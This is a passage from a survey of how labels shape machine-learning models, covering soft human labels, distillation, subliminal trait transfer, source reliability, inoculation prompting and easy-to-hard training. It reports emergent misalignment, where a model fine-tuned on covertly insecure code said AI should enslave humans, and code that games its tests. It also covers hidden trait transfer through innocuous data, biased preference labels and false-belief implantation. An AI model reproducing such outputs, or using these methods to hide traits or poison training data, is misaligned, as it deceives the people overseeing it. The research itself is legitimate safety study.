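Some researchers have argued that self-supervision itself makes models more robust. An influential early result comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images and also to say whether a program had turned each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees:

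loss = (log loss on the category) + 0.5 × (log loss on the rotation)

The program that turns the image also records the angle, so nobody has to add the second label by hand. A network might recognise a zebra by its stripes alone, but stripes don't show which way up the zebra is. To predict the rotation, the network therefore has to use shape, which fog or blur may affect less than texture.

Accuracy on ordinary images rose only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.5%, but on images corrupted by noise, blur, fog and the like, it rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. This looks like a real gain in robustness, and the training images and their categories were the same in both cases. But the network learned from the rotations as well as the human categories, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if self-supervision replaced the human categories.

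Direct comparisons of supervised and self-supervised learning have given mixed results. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compares networks pretrained on ImageNet with its category labels to contrastive networks pretrained without them. When the images in a later task had distorted brightness or shuffled patches, the supervised networks lost about 40% of their accuracy on average, and the contrastive networks lost between 33% and 37%.

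When the same kinds of distortion affected the *pretraining* images, contrastive learning became the less robust method. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a supervised network lost 6.7% of its accuracy and a contrastive one lost 28.0%. This is probably because contrastive learning depends on matching random crops of a picture, and a crop of a shuffled picture no longer resembles the whole. Cropping the images before shuffling them removed much of the loss. For one type of shuffling on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.6%. Contrastive learning was still less sensitive than supervised learning to a shortage of examples in some categories, an imbalance that its labels don't reflect.

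These percentages are relative losses, so they can make a poor model look robust. The same study includes MAE, a self-supervised network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. On CIFAR-100, MAE lost 29.0% of its accuracy on average, while DeiT, a supervised network of similar design, lost 37.7%. But MAE started at 53.7% accuracy and DeiT at 78.2%, and DeiT was still more accurate under all six distortions.

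Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, 2022) used more natural changes. They placed 3D models of everyday objects in front of photographic backgrounds, producing over 7 million images that varied in the object's pose, size and position, the background and the lighting. They adapted existing networks to recognise the objects in a standard arrangement, then changed one factor at a time. The supervised networks were slightly more robust on average than the self-supervised ones with linear probing, and clearly more robust when the whole network was fine-tuned.

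Many of these networks differed in design or training data, but two are fairly well matched. Both were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet photographs, one with category labels and the other with a contrastive method called SimCLR. After fine-tuning, the supervised network recognised 81.0% of new objects in the standard arrangement, and its accuracy fell by an average of 20.1 points when a factor changed. The SimCLR network recognised 83.0%, and its accuracy fell by 24.0 points. The difference is modest, and the supervised network had an improved training recipe. MAE again had the smallest drop with linear probing, but only because it recognised just 21.1% of the objects before any factor changed.

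These results suggest that the effect of self-supervision on robustness depends on the self-supervised task, as with colour changes and ripe fruit. Predicting rotations helped networks handle blur, but matching crops didn't help them handle objects seen from behind. The results don't support a general rule that self-supervision gives robustness.

### Labels that record disagreement

There is better evidence that the form of a label matters when the label contains *more* information about the same input. A dataset usually gives each image one category, even if its labellers disagreed. A soft label keeps the disagreement by giving each category a probability. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues created a dataset called CIFAR-10H by collecting about 51 judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a total of 511,400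 from 2,571 online workers.

Suppose that 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30% call it a dog. The loss compares the model's probabilities with the votes:

loss = −Σ p(category | image, people) × log p(category | image, model)

Suppose a photo of a cat is labelled 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". A model that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, and a model that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1% has a loss of 1.39. With the single label "cat", the losses would be 0.36 and 0.01, so training would favour the second model. The single label isn't exactly wrong, but it leaves out that this cat looks rather like a dog.

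Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the soft labels and on ordinary labels for the same images. They then tested the networks on other image sets, including ImageNet-Far, whose objects are only loosely related to the training categories, such as gazelles labelled as "deer" and zebras labelled as "horses".

| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human votes | Loss, single labels | Loss, human votes |
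|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on votes improved accuracy for every network on every test set, and the gain was larger on images less like the training data. The accuracy gains were small, though, and not all of them count as effective robustness, because ordinary accuracy rose too. Most of the benefit was a lower loss, because the networks trained on votes were much less confident when they were wrong.

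### Must the grades come from people?

Peterson and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from human uncertainty rather than from soft labels in general. To test this, they fine-tuned networks with several kinds of label. One alternative, mixup, needs no votes. It blends two images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label of 70% "cat" and 30% "truck". Another alternative gives every image in a category the category's average votes, so all cats get the same soft label. The table shows the loss of three of the networks on CIFAR-10.1 (lower is better).

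| Labels for fine-tuning | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category per image | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Average votes for the category | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Votes for the individual image | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

On these images, the category averages gave nearly all of the improvement that individual votes did, and for PyramidNet they gave more. Mixup, which uses no human uncertainty, helped two of the three networks. Votes on individual images were clearly better for predicting how people would divide over a new image. DenseNet's loss on this measure was 0.32 with individual votes, 0.39 with category averages and 0.36 with mixup. Someone who only wants the network to classify new images well could perhaps collect votes on a small sample and use the averages. But the CIFAR-10.1 images differ only mildly from the training images, and individual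 votes may matter more when the difference is larger.

The team also tried drawing one vote at random each time a network saw an image, instead of using the full distribution of votes as a soft label. The results were about equally good, as the formula for log loss implies.

In language tasks, the benefit of soft labels depends on the task and on how developers calculate the labels. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, trained the language model RoBERTa on four datasets with both crowd votes and a set of reference labels, then tested it on data from other sources. If seven of ten people choose one answer, the simplest soft label gives that answer 70%. Another common method, which applies an exponential function to the vote counts, gives it 98%. Two other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is.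 Wright and Augenstein also combined the four methods into a single distribution.

Models trained on soft labels did better than those trained on reference labels at two tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another and finding statements about causes in medical text. Both training sets had fewer than 1,000 examples, and the results varied a lot between runs. Reference labels worked best for identifying parts of speech, where there is usually one right answer. No single way of calculating soft labels was best on every task, but the combined distributions were always close to the best.

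In the remaining task, detecting toxic comments, Wright and Augenstein changed the labellers and kept the inputs the same, which the gene-activity study of supervision drift had failed to do. The training labels came from annotators chosen for their identities, including African American and LGBTQ people, and the test labels came from the dataset's original annotators. The comments were split at random, so training and test comments were of the same kind. A model trained on the new annotators' majority vote had an F1 score almost 20 points lower than one trained on the original annotations. (F1 combines the share of toxic comments that the model flags with the share of flagged comments that are toxic.) Soft labels made from the same new votes did much better, so much of the drop came from reducing the votes to one answer, which discarded the views of annotators who agreed with the original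 group.

### Similarity and language guidance

A label can also describe how inputs relate to each other. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate people's judgements of which images are more alike, then used it to adjust large pretrained vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people and were more robust to unfamiliar data. They learned from the teacher's imitation of human judgements, which suggests that graded labels can remain useful when a machine extends them to new images.

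Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, took the similarities from a language model instead. They wrote a description of each category and had a frozen language model convert it into an embedding. The network trains on ordinary categories, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = (log loss on the category) + λ × (average squared difference between S_image and S_text)

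For each pair of images in a batch, S_image is the similarity of the network's features for the two images, S_text is the similarity of their category descriptions, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are more alike than those of cats and trucks, the network learns features that are more alike for cats and dogs than for cats and trucks. Every image in a category has the same description, so the method adds information only about categories, not individual images.

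The guidance raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and from 10.6% to 15.0% on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The gain on ImageNet-R may be no larger than the gain on TinyImageNet would predict. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, training category models on more images raised their accuracy by 7.5 points on ImageNet and 4.9 points on ImageNet-R. The guided network gained 6.9 points on TinyImageNet and 4.4 points on ImageNet-R, a very similar ratio, although the networks and datasets differ.

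The results on misleading correlations are more striking. In one test, a network learned to classify faces as male or female from photographs in which most of the women were blonde and most of the men were not. Guidance raised the share of non-blonde women the network recognised from 27.7% to 47.7%.

Gowda and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the descriptions was responsible by giving the network deliberately wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, on the faces, and on DN4IL, where a network learns the same categories in six visual styles, one style at a time.

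| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | Faces | DN4IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 61.3% | 24.2% |
| Language model with random weights | 91.1% | 67.3% | 22.3% |
| Descriptions assigned to the wrong categories | 93.1% | 68.9% | 24.8% |
| Category names only | 95.0% | 70.0% | 26.3% |
| Correct descriptions | 95.1% | 72.1% | 27.7% |

Correct descriptions did best in every column, and Gowda and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the descriptions drives the gains. This seems right for DN4IL, where wrong descriptions gave little of the benefit. On the faces, however, wrong descriptions gave about 70% of it. The face test has only two categories, and swapping their descriptions leaves the similarity between them unchanged. If the team assigned the wrong descriptions by swapping, the network had the same training target in both cases. Most of the improvement on the faces probably came from the extra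 term making each category's features more uniform, which a suitable penalty could do without any language.

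## Can labels that look alike but come from different sources teach different things?

Labels from two sources can look alike to a person and still differ in ways that a model can learn. A model that writes labels may leave statistical traces of itself in them. A text may also name its source or give a reason for an answer, which then becomes part of the input. If two datasets are identical, however, they produce the same model whoever labelled them.

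### Distillation

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised it in 2015 as a way to compress large networks into small ones. Their teacher's soft labels indicated which other categories an image resembled, as the human votes on CIFAR-10 images did.

A confident teacher gives nearly all the probability to one category, which leaves little to learn from the rest. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the teacher's scores by a number *T*, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

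pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for category *i*, and the sum runs over all categories. Suppose a photograph scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". With *T* = 1, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 1%. With *T* = 2, they are about 69%, 25% and 6%, so the student gets a stronger signal that this cat looks a little like a dog.

In one experiment, the team removed every 3 from the handwritten digits that the student trained on. After the team corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

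### Subliminal learning

People could find the information about 3s by looking at those soft labels, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer that people can't detect by reading the labels, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved owls, using a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation). They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. Finally, they trained another copy of the model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining replies. This copy of GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% afterwards.

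Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt showed no such change. Other language models that inspected the numbers could not identify the animal, as Hadley and Gultepe recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Shuffling the numbers across replies, which kept every number but destroyed their order, greatly weakened the effect. So did using different models as teacher and student.

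Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight more tasks, although the strength varied. When the teacher wrote summaries, a liking for whales transferred almost completely, but a liking for giraffes didn't transfer at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and a filter kept only faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

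### The argument from shared weights

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could work. Suppose its output on number requests is *a* + *b* and its preference for owls is *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *b* by 0.2, which also raises its number output by 0.2. A student with the same starting weights is trained to match that output. Gradient descent raises *a* and *b* by 0.1 each, so the student's preference for owls rises by 0.1, even though it was never trained on anything about owls.

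In a different model, the number output might be *a* − *b*. To raise that output by 0.2, gradient descent raises *a* by 0.1 and lowers *b* by 0.1, which weakens the student's preference for owls.

The argument extends to large networks when the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix that records how much each weight affects each output on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by δ = η JᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

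Δ · δ = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from its teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher took a small gradient step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step either increases its own preference for owls or leaves it unchanged.

The proof covers one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, while the students in the experiments took many steps on sampled numbers. It shows that shared weights are enough under these conditions, but not whether they are necessary.

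Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If associations like this carried the preference, adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken the transfer. They used the same noisy copy of a model as both teacher and student. The change in preference instead became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This fits the toy example, where the connection between numbers and owls is an accident of the weights.

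### Is the effect an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It keeps each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

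*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA. In its experiments with a Qwen model, preferences transferred best at intermediate LoRA ranks and didn't transfer at all with full fine-tuning. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256.

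Those figures come from tests that used the same system prompt as the training, which introduced the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and applying them everywhere except that word removed it. The students' preferences therefore depended on a detail of the prompt unrelated to animals.

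The claim about rank has not held up well. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. With a separate learning rate for each rank, the preference also transfers at low ranks, and it transfers at high ranks and with full fine-tuning when the student gets many more examples. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model. LoRA seems to make the effect easier to produce with about 10,000 examples, but it isn't required.

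### The steering-vector explanation

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of what the student learns. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour in a particular way when added to the model's internal activations. The researchers computed one for each animal by averaging the difference between the activations with the animal prompt and with a neutral prompt.

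When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations but kept the animal prompt, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, students did acquire the preference. Training also shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. Undoing the shift in that direction removed more than half of the behaviour.

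The account helps to predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding the vector directly correlated with the effect of subliminal learning at 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the model's stated favourite, and nothing transferred. The account also explains why preferences transfer poorly between different models. A vector for "owl" also changes the numbers that a model writes, and these changes differ between models. Adding OLMo's own vectors to its activations made that model worse at predicting numbers from the corresponding Qwen teachers.

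Other results suggest that the account is incomplete. Hadley and Gultepe found the expected vector in students whose teachers got their preference from steering, but not in students whose teachers got it from a prompt. Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of vector, because Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the teacher's actual prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers. Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that sets a separate step size for each weight, but Tang and colleagues produced the effect without one by using a much higher learning rate.

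### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must start from the same weights. They used families of small language models, including Pythia, whose members differ in only one or two respects, such as their starting weights or the order of their pretraining data. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then generated number sequences. Students trained on these sequences under many settings. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and how large the gain was in those cases.

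| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

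Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, though they still make a very large difference. The medians for the lower rows exclude the large majority of runs, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

A preference may pass between models that have no weights in common because the teacher changes how often it writes each number, which any student can learn. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing the numbers in their training data with random draws that matched only the frequencies in the teacher's output. In Pythia models, this preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer from a teacher to a copy of itself. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5% to 36%, which is closer to the result of the original shuffling test.

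Transfer between models was much more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same model and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary distillation, as with the digit 3.

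Ordinary prose may also pass traits between models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on an online forum, describes using normal-looking text to transfer a positive view of subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families. Prose leaves more room than numbers for faint hints that both models interpret in the same way, so this is weaker evidence for a hidden code.

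### What the student acquires

The student often acquires something broader than the teacher's preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed a student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer.

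*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teacher models that expressed love for an animal or colour with teachers that expressed hatred of it. The original model named cats as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers. Students did so in 42% of answers when their teacher had expressed love for cats and 39% when it had expressed hatred, so they had mainly learned the topic rather than the attitude. The teacher's attitude mattered more for crimson, which students named as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when their teacher had expressed love for it and 3% when it had expressed hatred.

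The students in this study could also process images, although they had trained only on numbers. Amjith and colleagues connected some of them to an image generator that uses a language model to interpret requests. When the generator used a cat student instead of the original model, the request "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Students that had acquired a preference for a colour or an art style barely changed the images.

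### When a biased judge supplies only the preferences

In the experiments with numbers, the teacher wrote the whole answer. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the student writes the answers and another model only judges them. A neutral student wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A judge then calculated how much more likely each continuation became when the judge's system prompt said that it loved cats. The continuation with the largest increase received the label "preferred", and the one with the smallest received "rejected".

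The team trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, and another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Compared with a control, the first student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 on the team's scale and the second student's fell by 7.9. Both copies saw the same continuations, so the difference between them came entirely from the labels. The comparison with the control is weaker evidence about labels, because the judge also had some influence over the student's data by selecting two continuations out of five.

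The effect was weak for pandas, and the results were consistent across animals in only one version of the judging procedure. The judge and student were copies of the same model, and the judge's labels came from its internal probabilities instead of a written verdict. The experiment shows that preference labels can carry an unrelated trait, but not how often this happens when companies use one model to judge another.

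A biased model can also influence a student by selecting which existing labels the student trains on. In Logit-Linear Selection, a model scores each pair in an ordinary preference dataset by how much a prompt, such as one about loving owls, strengthens the model's preference for the answer labelled as better. Students that train on only the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the trait in the prompt, even though the answers and labels are unchanged.

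### Finding the teacher in the data

Subliminal learning may seem to show that a learner receives more than its pairs of inputs and labels. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show why it doesn't. Suppose a model with system prompt *s\** writes the labels, and someone then measures how well the same model predicts them with some other prompt *s*. The expected log loss is

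L(s) = H + D(s\*, s)

*H* measures how unpredictable the labels are even to a model given the original prompt. *D* measures how much the predictions under the two prompts differ, and is zero only when they are identical. The prompt that produced the data therefore gives the lowest expected loss, and under mild conditions no other prompt gives a loss as low.

Hu and colleagues used this to search for the prompt behind a set of numbers. Their method first finds a list of activations that predicts the numbers well, then has the model put it into words and keeps the wording with the lowest loss. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while most other methods never did. It also worked on some datasets that students had trained on without acquiring the preference, so those datasets did contain the information.

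The number lists thus look alike to people but have different probabilities, and a student learns from the difference. This is consistent with the claim that the source matters only through the pairs, but it undermines the common practice of checking a dataset by reading each label to confirm that it is acceptable. In the weak-to-strong experiments, a student can copy its teacher's mistakes because some labels are wrong, but a number list contains no wrong answers for a reader to find.

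### Statements from a reliable source

Training data sometimes includes the source of a claim. An encyclopedia and an anonymous forum may make the same claim, and a model could learn to give more weight to the encyclopedia. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using sources that had no prior reputation.

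The training data gave famous people meaningless aliases through definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for the source and "xyz" is the alias. It also included questions about each alias, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". The answers always fitted the person in the definition when it had one tag, and never did when it had the other.

The second stage of training used only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

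Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. The model no longer distinguished between the tags when only half the definitions with each tag had been right in the first stage. When the tags indicated with 95% accuracy which definitions were right, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition matched the answers. A definition from a usually reliable source could override correct answers in the training data.

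When the team asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This result is hard to explain, but it suggests that the model had partly learned to discount the bad source instead of trusting the good one. When the team combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

The team's leading explanation is that gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights, came to align. After the first stage, a step that helped the model predict a definition with the reliable tag was more likely to also help it answer questions about that alias, possibly because linking the two had helped earlier in training. The measurements support this alignment, but its cause remains unclear.

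Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a related test on GPT-3, a much larger model. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced description that agreed with one outlet. The team asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

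| How often TechNews was right | How often the model agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned which outlet was more reliable and applied this to chatbots for which it had no other evidence, but it only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

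*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as cases where the model infers the hypothesis that best explains its data, namely that one source is reliable. The tag is another feature of the input, so a learner trained only on input-label pairs can use it, just as a model can learn that a stamp in the corner of an image predicts a wrong label.

### Do models weigh real sources?

Later tests with realistic sources are less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained language models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known and credible people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. This made little difference to how firmly the models believed the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests.

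This doesn't contradict the experiments with tags, where the tags predicted which statements would agree with the rest of the data. The synthetic documents all supported the same false fact, so there was no conflict for a model to resolve, and learning which sources were reliable would not have helped it.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models weigh sources in a prompt, without further training. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. The correlation between a source's reliability and how much it changed a model's answer was only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the source's popularity. When asked, the models could judge reliability moderately well, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference ratings.

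One reason may be that pretraining rarely teaches the skill. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models are trained on text from many sources, in no particular order and without information about where each piece came from. They have to rely mostly on style. Developers could add source names to the text, but the tag experiments suggest that names help only if the data also show which sources are right. A false name would also have the same effect as a true one, because the model's only input is the text.

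### The same code for a different reason

A stated reason can change what a model learns even more. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

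A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. The persona account of fine-tuning gives a natural explanation. Secretly giving a user dangerous code is typical of a malicious character, whereas giving the same code to a teacher who asked for it is typical of a helpful one.

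The code alone therefore doesn't determine what the model learns. But the request is part of the input, so the two datasets contain different input-output pairs. If a teacher had wanted the code for a class but hadn't said so, the data and the resulting model would have been the same as in the first experiment.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups turned this observation into a training method in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training inputs, then leave it out when people use the model. Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English at test time.

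The method also reduced emergent misalignment and the transfer of traits through subliminal learning. Nevan Wichers and colleagues applied it to code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They added requests for such code to the training prompts, and the model became less likely to write it when nobody asked for it.

The log loss suggests why this works. Suppose a model would give an unwanted answer with a probability of 1%. Training on that answer produces a loss of 4.6. If an instruction first raises the probability to 80%, the loss is only 0.22. Training pushes the answer's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push falls from 0.99 to 0.20. Because the instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour, the weights need to change less. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which elicited the behaviour more strongly before training also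 gave better protection, as this explanation predicts.

Part of the benefit could arise simply because the model learns the unwanted behaviour but ties it to the inoculation prompt, whatever that prompt says. The wolf students similarly lost most of their preference when Nief and colleagues removed a system prompt that said nothing about wolves. A fair test should therefore include an irrelevant instruction for comparison and check whether prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt bring the behaviour back.

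The instruction also doesn't have to be the real reason for the answers. Researchers can add it to answers written earlier for another purpose, and the model responds to the reason given in the text. The method therefore takes little work to apply to an existing dataset, but developers have to know what is wrong with the labels before they can write an instruction requesting that flaw.

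## Can training avoid the cases its labellers get wrong?

Inoculation prompting only helps developers who know what is wrong with their labels. If people can't answer a question reliably, there may be nobody who knows. Developers could then keep human labels for such questions out of training. They could label only easy questions and hope that the model extrapolates to harder ones, let the model work out the labels itself, or reward results that a program can check.

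### Training on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well language models answer hard questions after learning only from easy ones. They used science questions, maths problems and trivia, which they sorted by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and several other measures. Their score, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), is

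SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions, either after learning from easy or hard examples or with no examples at all. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, its SGR is 80%.

For Llama-2-70B, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of difficulty, even with only eight or ten examples in the prompt. Ten school questions are unlikely to teach a model university physics, so Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, as the selection claim predicts. The examples also seem to have done more than show the answer format, because accuracy changed when the team instead used trivially simple questions in the same format.

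Easy labels can be the better choice if hard ones contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues added errors to hard labels at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the easy labels gave higher accuracy on university questions. But easy labels helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. The SGR on university questions was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

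The researchers needed test questions with known answers, so the experiment can't show what happens on questions that nobody can answer. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

### An evaluator trained on easy problems

People can often recognise a good solution to a problem they couldn't have solved. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same is true of models, using competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty. The researchers withheld the solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. They trained an evaluator on solutions to the easier problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, then had it score attempts at problems of every level.

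One way to use these scores is a weighted vote. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score wins. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right using a weighted vote among 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary vote among 256. The advantage was larger on hard problems.

Sun and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, with a smaller model.

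| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Solutions to levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Solutions to levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The model in the last row beat the one trained on solutions to every level, although it had seen no solutions to hard problems. But nearly all of its improvement was on easy problems. The test contained about 260 hard problems, so the rise in accuracy on them from 14.9% to 16.0% is about three more problems solved. With a different reinforcement learning method, adding hard problems to training reduced accuracy on levels 4 and 5 to 10.7%. The evaluator was apparently more useful for choosing among solutions to hard problems than for teaching a model to write them.

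### Which rule the easy examples teach

Good accuracy on harder questions doesn't show which rule a model has learned. Clymer, Baker and colleagues studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023), using 69 pairs of datasets. They trained reward models on one dataset from each pair to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested them on the other dataset. A reward model trained only on Python programming tasks chose correctly on 84% of questions about US history.

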